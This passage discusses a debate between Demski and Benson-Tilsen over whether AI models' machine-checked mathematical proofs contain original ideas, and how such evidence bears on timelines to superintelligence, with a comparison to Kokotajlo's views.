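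The mathematical results are closer to the other kind. When Demski wrote, the models he asked to prove new theorems usually produced a plausible argument with a basic error, and newer models only made the errors harder to spot. A proof that a computer has checked step by step doesn't have that problem. Benson-Tilsen could still say that these proofs combine ideas from human papers and contain no originary ones. That may be true, but mathematicians also build on each other's papers, and he would need to explain what would make an idea in a model's proof originary.

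If a model that had seen very little human writing on several fields developed their main concepts for itself, Benson-Tilsen would have to accept that the ability he considers missing had arrived. Demski agreed that models did badly on novel tasks, needed far more data than people and made poor use of what they knew, and said that timelines should be longer if these weaknesses lasted. He also said that he tended to expect superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and in less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo.
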